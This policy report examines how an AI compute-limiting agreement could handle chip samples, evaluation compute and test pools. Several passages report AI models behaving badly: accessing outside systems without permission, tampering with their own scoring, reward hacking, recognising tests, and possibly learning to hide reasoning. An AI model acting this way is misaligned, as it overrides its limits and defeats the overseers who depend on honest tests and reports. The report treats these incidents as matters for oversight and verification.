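Chipmakers publish some figures for the boards they give to universities and programmers, but apparently none for early samples to customers. In *Ascend* (2025), Huawei promised developers 30,000 boards a year and 1,500 PFLOPS of computing power. One PFLOPS is $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. Huawei did not specify the number format, but if it was 16-bit, the computing power would be about 1,500 H100-equivalents. Huawei also announced a programme to donate 100,000 boards carrying either its Ascend AI chips or its Kunpeng general-purpose processors.

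Huawei did not say which chip the 30,000 boards would carry. Its small Ascend boards for students perform up to about 20 trillion 8-bit operations per second, roughly a hundredth of an H100's speed. Together, 30,000 of them would be about as fast as 300 H100s. The same number of boards with data-centre chips could fill one of the larger AI data centres.

NVIDIA's *Call for Proposals* of March 2026 offers university researchers up to two DGX Sparks and up to 30,000 hours on H100s. Vanderbilt University's *NVIDIA Academic Grant Program* describes another part of the programme, whose hardware option is up to eight workstation or server cards. A researcher can receive one award a year, but the call gives no total for the programme.

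### Five hundred of what?

If an agreement lets a chipmaker lend out 500 "systems" and each is a server with eight chips, the chipmaker can lend out 4,000 chips. The table uses the B200's 16-bit speed, about 2.25 times that of an H100, except for the DGX Spark, whose figure is a rough estimate.

| 500 units on loan | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark desktop computers | 500 | About 60 |
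| Boards with one B200 | 500 | 1,125 |
| Servers with eight B200s | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| Racks with 72 B200s | 36,000 | 81,000 |

A limit on the number of systems would allow over a thousand times as much computing in the last case as in the first. A limit on the number of chips would be better, but it would loosen as chips got faster, just as a limit on the number of centrifuges alone would have loosened in Iran as centrifuges improved. The allowance should therefore be set in H100-equivalents.

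The risk also depends on how much each borrower holds. One server with eight B200s is 18 H100-equivalents, just above the size at which MIRI's draft would require registration. Running at 40 percent of its rated speed, the server would take 16 days to reach the draft's approval threshold for training runs and more than four years to reach the banned level. A single server on loan is therefore a small risk, but all 500 connected together would reach the banned level in about three days.

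### Which tasks would still be possible?

Without a fixed site, an agreement could use a register of named holders, loans with a return date, remote access to boards that the maker keeps, or boards with reduced performance.

| Developer's task | Register | Loan | Remote access | Slower chip | No fast links between servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write and correct programs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
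| Measure the speed of a model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Within one server |
| Fit the board into a server and test its cooling | Yes | Yes | No | Fit only | Yes |
| Keep code and models away from the chipmaker | Yes | Yes | Difficult | Yes | Yes |
| Maintain software for years | Yes | Only with renewals | While access lasts | Partly | Partly |

### A register of holders

A register would list each board's serial number, its holder and the address where the holder keeps it. This would hardly hinder developers, although some customers would not want competitors to learn what they were testing. Inspectors could visit some of the addresses and ask to see the boards.

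Chips that can report their own location would reduce the number of visits. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that owners could use this feature to show that their chips have not gone to restricted buyers. Inspectors could compare the reported location with the address in the register, if they trusted the chip's report.

A board's registered address can be correct without showing who controls the board. Haslam (2026) reported in *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* that one of the two companies was among Nvidia's "preferred partners", and that the other had changed its name after its Chinese parent was blacklisted. A register of names and addresses would have listed both as Californian businesses, so it would also have to include each holder's ultimate parent company.

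### Loans with a return date

Apple lends modified iPhones to security researchers for 12 months at a time, with the option to renew. The phone remains Apple's property, only people Apple has authorised may use it, and it must stay on the borrower's premises. Apple limits the number available each year but does not publish the limit. The programme fixes where each phone is kept even though Apple does not own the building. An agreement could similarly name the borrower's laboratory as the permitted place for a sample board.

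American export law has a comparable arrangement. *Temporary imports, exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) (TMP)*, a rule from the Commerce Department's export-control agency (BIS), lets companies send many goods abroad temporarily without a licence. It does not cover items that a customer ordered before shipment or that the company intends to rent out abroad. The goods must normally return within a year unless they are used up or destroyed. An exporter that wants more time must apply at least 90 days before the year ends, and the agency can extend the stay to four years in total.

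For a demonstration, the exporter must also keep ownership and "effective control" of the goods, directly or through a sales representative. It can demonstrate them at any one site for at most 120 days after installation. The rule sets no limit on the number of items, so a company could run many demonstrations at once.

Advanced AI chips for China do not qualify for the demonstration provision. eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions*, as in force in July 2026, rules out most licence exceptions for these chips when they go to China or several other countries. The same restrictions apply to companies anywhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The only temporary export provision still available is the one for goods "to be inspected, tested, calibrated, or repaired abroad".

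The provision does not define "tested", which could include a customer's trial of a sample. The word seems more likely to cover only items that the exporter sends to a laboratory to find out whether they work. A customer that runs its own models on a chip to decide whether to buy it is doing something closer to a demonstration. If such trials counted as tests, exporters could easily avoid the exclusion of demonstrations.

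The exporter can apply for a licence instead. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), applications for China and Macau can receive case-by-case review if the chip has a processing performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and if other conditions are met. The score is roughly the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in each number. In the 16-bit format, an H100 scores about 16,000 and a B200 about 36,000, so the B200 is over the score limit.

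The licence rules suit sales better than loans. Applications for advanced AI chips appear to require purchase orders, according to CustomsMobile, so a customer that wants to try a chip before deciding whether to buy it would have no order to submit. The temporary exception is unavailable once there is an order. An AI chip agreement would need a category for such loans.

An allowance for sample boards would also need a way to enforce the return date. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes *offline licensing*, in which a chip stops working unless it has an up-to-date licence from a regulator. The paper estimated that some existing chips with certain common security features could support this within a year through an update to their built-in software. If the regulator did not renew the licence after the return date, an overdue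 board would stop working. Offline licensing would be least reliable on the earliest samples, because their built-in software may be unfinished and their borrowers are often experts looking for faults in it.

### Samples sent to Chinese customers

Nvidia's B30A, a chip designed for the Chinese market, is an example of samples going out before a government has decided whether to allow sales. In August 2025 Nvidia hoped to deliver samples to Chinese clients as early as September, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia working on new AI chip for China that outperforms the H20* (2025). By early November several customers had samples, and the White House had told other agencies that it would not permit sales. Reuters' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025) attributes both points to The Information, a technology publication. A White House official confirmed the ban, according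 to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia's downsized AI chip*.

There seems to be no public record of how many B30A samples Nvidia sent, which export rule it used or whether it got any back. A few boards would not have mattered much, because the chip is useful for training large models mainly in big clusters. But an agreement that exempted samples would need records of these details from the start.

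China's internet regulator stopped a different trial in September 2025. It told companies to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip designed to avoid American export restrictions, and to cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Several companies had already begun testing with Nvidia's server suppliers and had indicated that they would order tens of thousands, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025), which cited the Financial Times. Such informal promises would weaken any rule that separates samples from sales by whether the customer has placed an order.

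Some trials are large. In June 2026 a Chinese cloud company planned to test more than 300 servers with Nvidia's new Vera processor before deciding on official orders, according to The Standard's *Nvidia begins Vera CPU sales pitch to Chinese clients, sources say*. Each server has two processors priced at more than $20,000 each, so the trial would involve over 600 processors worth more than $12 million before discounts. Vera is a general-purpose processor, which faces looser export controls than AI chips. A similar trial of 300 eight-chip AI servers would involve 2,400 chips, too many for an exemption meant for samples.

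The Standard also reported that Chinese clients planned to test Vera in their data centres abroad first. If an agreement assigned boards to countries only by location, boards that a Chinese company tested in Malaysia, for example, would count against Malaysia's allowance.

Outsiders can have trouble establishing whether a shipment is even planned. *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip* (Liu, August 2026) reported that Nvidia would begin small-batch shipments of another chip for China by the end of the year and that several customers had placed orders. Nvidia denied the report and said it had no China-specific version of the product on its roadmap, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia denies report it is rolling out China AI chip by year-end* (2026). If customers had placed orders, the shipments would have been sales, even in small batches.

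### Remote access

Remote access is the closest substitute for a test range, because the boards can stay in the maker's named laboratories while developers use them over the internet. Nvidia already limits such use in its university grants. A researcher gets at most 30,000 H100-hours, can use no more than eight chips at once and loses unused hours after six months. With all eight chips running, the hours last 156 days. At 40 percent of the H100's rated speed, they amount to about $4.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or 4 percent of the level at which MIRI's draft bans training.

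Some developers would object to putting unreleased code or models on a chipmaker's computers. A company whose models compete with Nvidia's might reasonably want its own board. Remote access also gives a developer computing power without any board crossing a border, which is why the American export rule of November 2026 covers remote access when the amount of computing power is large. The chipmaker would have to record who used the boards and for how long.

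### Slower boards and missing links

A slowed chip is enough to check that a program gives the right answers, but most buyers also want to know how fast the program runs. They would have to rely on the maker's claims about the chip's full speed.

Restricting the links between chips would do less harm. Nvidia considered a similar restriction for a China-only chip whose samples Chinese clients had already tested. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new B30 AI GPU won't be sold before September* reports that the company might disable NVLink, its fast connection between chips, to satisfy export rules.

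Many developers would still need some fast links between chips. DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 671 gigabytes, and a B200 has about 180 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least four chips. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes selling chips in fixed sets and limiting the data rate between sets to prevent unauthorised training. A sample set could have eight chips, with normal links inside the server and only slow links to the outside. Developers could then run a model of that size, but they could not test software that divides work among hundreds of chips.

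A reasonable standard loan would be one server per borrower, kept at an address listed in the register, for a renewable term of one year. All of the chipmaker's loans would count toward a single cap, measured in H100-equivalents. Developers who needed more could use the chipmaker's boards remotely. A customer that wanted 300 servers for a trial would have to count them under its own ceiling.

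## Could computing for model evaluations have its own allowance?

An *evaluation* uses working chips to test an AI model, whereas a developer who borrows a sample board is testing the chip itself. The evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, records what it does and scores the results. Many tasks come with tools, such as a text editor or the means to run programs, and one attempt can last hours. Evaluators often repeat a task because a model may fail it once and succeed the next time. Testers run cybersecurity evaluations many thousands of times, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

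Some evaluators also train the model further, or fine-tune it, to bring out hidden abilities. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, began as part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement that ARC would itself have to fine-tune the final version of GPT-4 before anyone could reliably judge the model's risks.

An *evaluation sandbox* is a closed computing environment for such tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems that splits each attempt between two compartments without network access. In one, the model works with mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 research papers. In the other, a program checks the proofs the model submits.

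A sandbox is a little like a missile test range, but it is software and can run on any suitable chip. An allowance could therefore cover either chips set aside for sandboxes or running time on ordinary chips, or both. Chips set aside for testing are easier to count, but many would sit idle between models. An allowance of running time avoids that waste, but inspectors would have to know what each chip was doing.

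### What evaluations cost

The best public figures come from the same benchmark, which consists of 68 problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has one attempt at each problem and must stop when it has spent $300 or worked for 72 hours, whichever comes first. A full run therefore costs at most $20,400. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the actual cost for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, at roughly $20,000. Astra solved two problems, at a cost of $218 and $247, and four other models solved none.

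These are the prices that outside customers pay to run the models. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour for an H100, $20,000 pays for about 6,700 hours, or 93 H100s for three days. The real amount of computing was probably smaller, since the developer's prices presumably include a profit.

Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets, and Astra solved three more problems. Those solutions cost between $363 and $1,384 each, so the $300 limit would have ruled them out. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much as the benchmark run. An evaluation allowance that is too small could therefore make a model look less capable than it is, which is dangerous if a government relies on the result.

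By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Many of the solutions came in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. It is unclear how much of the difference came from larger budgets and how much from better models.

METR and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, do not appear to publish a cost per evaluation. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That would rent about 2,700 H100s for a year at $3 an hour each, though much of the money presumably goes to staff.

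A developer needs more than this because it tests many versions of each model. Suppose it runs 200 evaluations on each of 20 versions a year, and each evaluation costs as much as the Erdős benchmark. The total would be $80 million, enough to rent about 3,000 H100s all year. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work it monitors. Monitoring the evaluations at that rate would raise the developer's needs to about 3,650 H100s.

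Before the cost of monitoring, $80 million is 0.16 percent of OpenAI's $50 billion computing commitment for 2026. A large developer could easily fit its evaluations under a ceiling on chips, so it has little need for an exemption. An exemption could also hide a large training run. In a year, 3,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed would perform about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, nearly twice the estimated amount used to train GPT-4.

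An allowance is more useful in three other situations: when outside evaluators have no chips of their own, when a limit on training could prevent an evaluator from fine-tuning a model, and when a halt on AI development could stop evaluations altogether.

### Where evaluation becomes training

In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a model attempts a task and a program scores the attempt. An evaluation does the same and ends there, but in RL the training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, and the cycle repeats.

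The Erdős benchmark could serve either purpose. Its proof checker scores each attempt automatically, which is what RL needs. A developer could also save the successful proofs and train another model on them months later, on other chips. The evaluation pool would then have produced training data even though nobody trained a model in it.

For safety, OpenAI requires the same monitoring for RL training as for evaluations with tools, if the model is at least as capable as its Sol model. A model can also confuse training with evaluation. During an OpenAI training run in September 2026, a model inferred that its task might come from BrowseComp, a published benchmark for finding obscure information, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

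Some safety tests consist mainly of training. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed RL environments, in which the model could earn a high score by cheating, to learn whether such flaws could lead to more serious misbehaviour. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to attack computer systems and tamper with its own scoring, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. An evaluation allowance would have had to include training to permit this experiment, even though the training produced a model that nobody should release.

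An agreement could not bar test results from ever affecting a model, since developers test models partly to correct them. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic noticed that its Mythos Preview model was learning to earn rewards without doing the assigned tasks. The company discarded three days of training and restarted from a saved copy. A more workable rule would let people use evaluation results to make decisions but prohibit training software from using the scores or the model's answers directly.

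Several records could help inspectors apply such a rule:

| Record | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Digital fingerprint of the model before and after a test | Whether anyone changed that copy | Training on another copy |
| Log of jobs, chips and hours | Whether declared tests account for the computing used | A training run under a false name |
| Record of model versions loaded onto the chips | Frequent updates, which are typical of RL | Training that happens later |
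| Full transcripts | Whether the model worked on the declared tasks | What happened to the transcripts afterwards |
| List of everyone who received transcripts and scores | Whether a training team had them | Secret copies |

A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from all of a model's internal numbers, so it changes if even one of them does. The record of versions helps distinguish RL training from an ordinary evaluation because RL software keeps sending an updated model to the chips that produce the attempts, whereas an ordinary evaluation uses the same model throughout.

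Current methods can produce most of these records but cannot prove that they are complete. Epoch AI keeps full transcripts, meters spending and publishes its testing code. This is good practice for an organisation with little reason to cheat, but a rival government would want stronger evidence. Most evaluations are probably also too small for the verification methods in RAND's working paper.

Even honest developers can lose track of their training data. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning in some runs. It tries to avoid this because such training could teach a model to hide its reasoning. It traced the error to several misconfigurations. If a company with full access to its own systems can make this mistake, an outside inspector could easily miss a deliberate transfer of evaluation data.

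It would be easier to limit the amount of training inside the evaluation pool. Training takes about 6 FLOP for each internal number that the model uses on each *token*, or word fragment. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its numbers on any one token, so fine-tuning it on a billion tokens would take

$$6 \times 3.7 \times 10^{10} \times 10^{9} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{20}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

This is about 2 percent of the level at which MIRI's draft agreement would require approval for a training run. An allowance of $10^{21}$ FLOP per model would cover four such tests and be a thousandth of the level the draft bans. RL would use up the allowance faster, because the model also has to generate its attempts. But a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, so evaluators would need to guard or delete the altered copies.

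### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, models under test or in training at several organisations accessed external computer systems without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic each responded by stopping some of its work, including evaluations.

| Company and period | What stopped | What continued or restarted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL training of its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Smaller training runs and evaluations, while the largest planned run stayed on hold |
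| Anthropic, from late July | External cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and higher-risk RL for several weeks | The evaluations and most of the RL had restarted by 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | RL training and internal use restarted on 1 October |

Anthropic also briefly paused its own cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

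OpenAI's September announcement shows how wording can leave it unclear which evaluations are allowed. The company stopped the training run in which the incident had occurred and paused all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. *Inference* means running a model without training it. If "with tool-use" applies to all three activities, tests in which a model only answers questions could have continued, but if it applies only to inference, all evaluations of those models had to stop. The first reading seems more likely because the danger came from tools, but two rival governments could argue about such a phrase for months.

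OpenAI also needed testing to end the pause. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed the repair and done more *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It then used teams of AI agents to carry out the attacks. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI and its suppliers had to fix, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. If those agents ran on the company's most capable models, they needed an exception to the pause. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research found several more vulnerabilities.

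OpenAI had been more explicit in August. It held back its largest planned run while it checked its safeguards with smaller runs and evaluations, and it moved safety research to its newly secured systems before other work. An international halt could follow the same order. Without a clause allowing such work, a government that obeyed the halt literally might not be able to gather the evidence needed to lift it.

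The case for stopping evaluations is that they can be dangerous themselves. Cybersecurity evaluators often switch off a model's usual safeguards to measure its full ability. A halt that exempted all evaluations would have left the riskiest of these tests running in July. But Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not led it to expect such serious misbehaviour, and it has since added new ones. A long ban on evaluation would have delayed those new tests.

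A halt could instead set different terms for different evaluations. Tests consisting only of questions could continue. Tests that give the model tools could restart once someone had checked the sandbox, a check Anthropic now asks its outside partners to make before every evaluation. Tests that need internet access or further training would require separate approval. Anthropic already reviews internet access for unreleased models with its outside evaluators, to see whether the evaluators can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its permitted scope.

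### Who should hold the allowance?

Developers have the chips and know their models best. They also have to test throughout training, so it is impractical to do all the testing elsewhere. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. Serious risks may arise earlier, while a company is using the model internally. Some risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently.

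A developer also has the strongest incentive to call training "evaluation", and would lose the most from an unfavourable result. Since its own tests would use so little of its computing, it should probably run them on chips that count toward its ceiling. During a halt, it would need permission to use those chips for tests, but it wouldn't need extra chips.

*Embedded evaluators* are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees this kind of access. They have company hardware and office space but cannot see customer data or the design of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public. Other evaluators start with less access and may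 need the company's approval to publish.

The amount of computing that METR can use at Anthropic does not appear to be public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about the company's computing among the commercially sensitive facts that it cannot share publicly. Yet an evaluator who can read everything but run very little may learn too little. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns more generally that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources.

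Evaluators have depended on developers for computing for some time. METR's earlier work, for example, relied partly on computing credits from the companies whose models it studied. Depending on developers for money raises the same concern. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic would pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic thought pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

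An agreement could reduce this dependence by reserving computing time for embedded evaluators at each leading developer. The chips would stay in the developer's data centre and count toward its ceiling, but the developer could not withdraw the computing time if it disliked the results. At the assumed rental price, 500 H100s would cost about $13 million for a year and could run the Erdős benchmark about 650 times in that period. The evaluators could also check the developer's records against what they saw, without publishing its secrets.

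This arrangement also has a security advantage, because the models would not have to leave the building. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. A copy of an unreleased model would be a much more attractive target.

Public institutes do not depend on developers for their income, and they can test models from several companies in the same way. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits them with materially improving the company's security. But public control alone does not make a test safe, since one of the summer's incidents occurred during UK AISI's testing.

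Governments may soon require more of this work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory tests by qualified third parties covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and the automation of AI research. He also wants a government agency to be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Such an agency would need a way to check a disputed result without using the developer's staff.

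Under a treaty, however, a public institute belongs to one of the parties. If the United States could give CAISI any number of exempt chips, China would have reason to suspect that they were being used for a government training project, and the United States would have the same worry about a Chinese institute. An institute's chips should therefore count toward its country's ceiling. Its staff could test unreleased models using the time reserved at the developer's site, so the institute would need only a small pool of its own chips for testing released models and developing new tests.

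## What would stop such pools from growing?

The owner of an exempt pool of 1,000 validation chips can expand it by adding chips, replacing the old ones with faster ones, or opening more laboratories with chips of their own. The owner can also put the chips to another use, such as training a model for sale. The pool then looks the same, but the exemption covers work that the agreement was meant to limit.

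The arms treaties used eight kinds of rule to restrain their test and training allowances:

| Rule | Treaty example | Growth it restrained | Main weakness for AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | START I: 20 test heavy bombers | More items | New chips are faster |
| Percentage limit | SALT II: increases of less than 15 percent | More items | Nobody has a starting count |
| Falling limit | START I: 45 test launchers, later 40 | More items | Speed rises faster than the number falls |
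| Place under the overall ceiling | New START: 800 launchers and bombers | More items, including relabelled ones | A small pool can still break a limit on training |
| Named site | START I: test ranges | More sites | People elsewhere can use the chips |
| Time limit | START I: 45-day visits to test ranges | Another use, under cover of a visit | A large training run can take days |
| Replacement rule | SALT II: 16 test aircraft | More items outside the pool | A chip is easy to hide |
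| Ban on conversion | SALT II: test launchers | Another use | A chip needs no conversion |

None of the eight dealt with performance. START I limited it separately, through a cap on *throw-weight*, which is roughly the weight of warheads and related equipment that a missile can carry. According to the text on the Federation of American Scientists website, each side's deployed missiles could have a total throw-weight of up to 3,600 tonnes. Missiles at test ranges were outside this limit, which was tolerable because there were few of them and a new missile takes many years to develop. The same gap would be harder to tolerate for AI chips, because Nvidia has brought out a much faster chip about every two years.

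### Limits on the number of chips

A percentage limit needs a starting number, and SALT II had none for test launchers. The problem would be worse for chips because no outsider can count them from above. Sales figures don't include test chips, and even total sales are uncertain. Epoch AI estimates them from revenue, company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and for Huawei it relies on analysts alone.

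The parties could declare their holdings when the agreement starts, but chipmakers that expected this would have a reason to stock up on test chips first. Having the parties declare what they held on an earlier date would prevent that, if the companies' old records were good enough.

Setting the pool as a share of each country's chip production would be a mistake, because the pool would then grow with the industry. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of newly sold chips has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that continued, a pool that began at 1,000 H100-equivalents would reach about 39,000 after four years.

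Lowering the limit on the number of chips may not stop a pool's computing power from growing if the limit falls slowly. START I reduced its limit on test launchers from 45 to 40, a cut of 11 percent over seven years. If each chip's performance grew by 36 percent a year, a pool that shrank by 11 percent over the same period would still end up with more than seven times its original computing power. The number of chips would have to fall by about 26 percent a year to keep total computing power constant.

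### How fast do chips improve?

If performance per chip doubles every two years, a pool of 1,000 chips that its owner keeps up to date has, after four years, the computing power of

$$1{,}000 \times 2^{4/2} = 4{,}000$$

of the original chips.

The measured rate of chip improvement depends on the metric. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that machine-learning performance per chip has grown about 1.6 times a year since 2015. Another Epoch AI series, which tracks 16-bit arithmetic, shows growth of 36 percent a year, or a doubling every 2.3 years. The lower figure leaves out gains from circuits designed for AI and from shorter number formats.

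| Growth in performance per chip | Computing power of 1,000 up-to-date chips after four years | Chips allowed after four years if the cap is on computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 36 percent a year | 3.4 times the original | About 290 |
| Doubling every two years | 4 times | 250 |
| 60 percent a year | 6.6 times | About 150 |

The next few years may be closer to the top row than the bottom one. Part of the growth came from shorter number formats, and Epoch AI thinks there is little or no room to shorten them further. However, averages can hide big jumps. The B200 of March 2024 has about seven times the 16-bit speed of the A100 of March 2020, so a chipmaker that replaced 1,000 A100s with 1,000 B200s would have exceeded even the bottom row.

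A cap on the number of chips would also treat the two likely parties, the United States and China, unequally. Epoch AI found that Nvidia's B200 has three times the computing power of Huawei's Ascend 910C. If each country kept 1,000 of its own chips, the American pool would therefore have three times as much computing power. If the cap were set in H100-equivalents instead, China could keep three times as many chips. The United States might object to that, but it is the fairer result if the worry is what someone could train on the pool.

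Changing the unit to H100-equivalents stops the growth in computing power but can eventually leave the chipmaker with too few chips for testing. The main reliability test takes 231 chips, however fast they are. If performance grew by 60 percent a year, a cap that allowed 1,000 B200s today would allow only about 150 of the newest chips in four years. Since the chipmaker needs a certain number of chips and the risk to the other side comes from their combined speed, a sensible agreement would limit both the number of chips and their total computing power, with enough room in the computing limit for a few years of normal progress.

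H100-equivalents also don't capture some kinds of improvement. Epoch AI bases its conversions on each chip's maximum speed in an 8-bit format and considers them most accurate for training. Running a finished model depends more on memory and on the links between chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity for *agentic inference* (running models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. If a pool's mix of chips had changed in the same way as the world's, its capacity for agentic inference could have grown about 77 percent without any added H100-equivalents. This flaw is modest for an agreement that mainly limits training, but it would matter more if the parties also wanted to limit how many AI agents each side could run.

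A cap on the pool's cost would be worse than a cap in either unit. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar rose about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, the same budget would buy nearly five times as much computing power after four years.

### Sites, time limits and other uses

START I required test launchers to be kept at test ranges, but this did not stop a side from declaring more ranges. The treaty limited each side to five space launch facilities, "unless otherwise agreed". An AI agreement would need a similar limit on laboratories, since inspectors can visit only so many. That limit would not control remote use of the chips, so inspectors would need records of the chips' users as well as the laboratories' addresses.

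Time limits, like limits on chip numbers, loosen as chips get faster. A thousand linked B200s would need about 13 days to reach the amount of compute at which MIRI's draft bans training, well under the 45 days that START I allowed a visiting launcher. A thousand chips made four years later would need between two and four days. A yearly allowance of chip-days would loosen at the same rate, so it is better to set the allowance in FLOP.

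Even a ban on linking chips beyond one server would weaken as chips improved. Eight B200s would need more than four years to reach the banned level, but if performance grew by 60 percent a year, eight of the chips available four years from now could reach it in about eight months. The limit on links should therefore also be set in H100-equivalents.

SALT II banned the conversion of test launchers on the assumption that conversion would take visible work. Someone can switch a chip from testing to training by starting a different program. An agreement can still ban the switch, which would give the other side grounds for a complaint, but inspectors could not see a violation by looking at the hardware.

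### After the test

A missile test uses up the missile, so START I counted a canister as holding a missile only until the owner launched the missile or removed it for elimination. A range with 25 missiles that fires ten a year has five left after two years, unless its owner brings in more. Testing therefore reduces the stock, and a side that wants to keep a large reserve at its ranges has to avoid testing.

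Test chips accumulate. Suppose a chipmaker takes 1,000 new chips each year for testing and keeps the old ones. After the fourth delivery it has 4,000. If performance rises by 36 percent a year, together they have 6.7 times the computing power of the first 1,000. (A test launcher also survives a launch, so it is a closer parallel than the missile, but a launcher is no use without a missile in it.)

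The old chips keep much of their value. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip was published a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release. A chip that spends its first year on a test bench could still have several useful years left, unless the tests wore it out.

The simplest answer is to destroy the chips. At the 2025 price of an H100, destroying 1,000 chips would waste about $31 million, a minor loss for Nvidia but one that might bankrupt a start-up. It would also waste high-bandwidth memory, which is the most expensive part of an AI chip and was perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025. Destruction makes most sense for chips that have been through reliability testing in ovens.

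Returning sample boards is useful because it ends the borrower's access, but it does not reduce the maker's total. If returned boards no longer counted as loans and didn't count as validation chips either, the maker could build up an uncounted stock by asking for its boards back.

It is better to transfer most working chips into the counted stock. SALT II banned the equivalent transfer for launchers, but such a ban would do harm for chips, because the owner would have to either destroy a good chip or keep it in the exempt pool. A transferred chip counts toward the overall ceiling, so the owner gains nothing that the agreement doesn't already allow.

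A chip register could handle changes of status as New START did. When a missile came out of its launcher, both became non-deployed, and the owner had five days to notify the other side, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. The parties recorded the change in their shared database. A chip register should also keep every chip listed until someone confirms its destruction, much as SALT II kept weapons under its limits until their owner had removed them by an agreed procedure.

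### Who gains from calling a chip a test chip?

If test chips have a separate allowance, a company at its ceiling can gain an extra working chip by calling one of its chips a test item. An allowance of 1,000 B200s would be 2,250 H100-equivalents, or 0.45 percent of a ceiling of 500,000. At the assumed rent of $3 an hour per H100-equivalent, those chips could earn about $59 million a year. That is enough to tempt some companies, but too little to change the balance between two countries.

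Companies would probably start by overstating their needs in good faith. An engineer who needs 400 chips but asks for 600 has no reason to give back the other 200, and after a year someone finds a use for them. Many states keep mines for training under the Mine Ban Treaty but leave them idle, which suggests that stocks can stay larger than their purpose requires even when nobody plans to cheat.

Under a shared ceiling, labelling a chip as a test item no longer raises the total allowed. Each test chip takes the place of a working one, so the same $59 million becomes the cost of testing. A chipmaker would still run the tests its customers insist on, because they won't buy chips that fail. It would more likely start by cutting tests that mainly benefit others, such as a search for rare faults in a design already on sale, or a loan of boards to researchers who will never be large customers.

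A large cloud company could easily make room under the ceiling for its tests, but a chip designer that owns few working chips would have to get places from a government or buy them from a company with chips to spare. This is the best argument for a small separate allowance, though it is weaker for large clusters, whose owners already have places.

### Room for new designs

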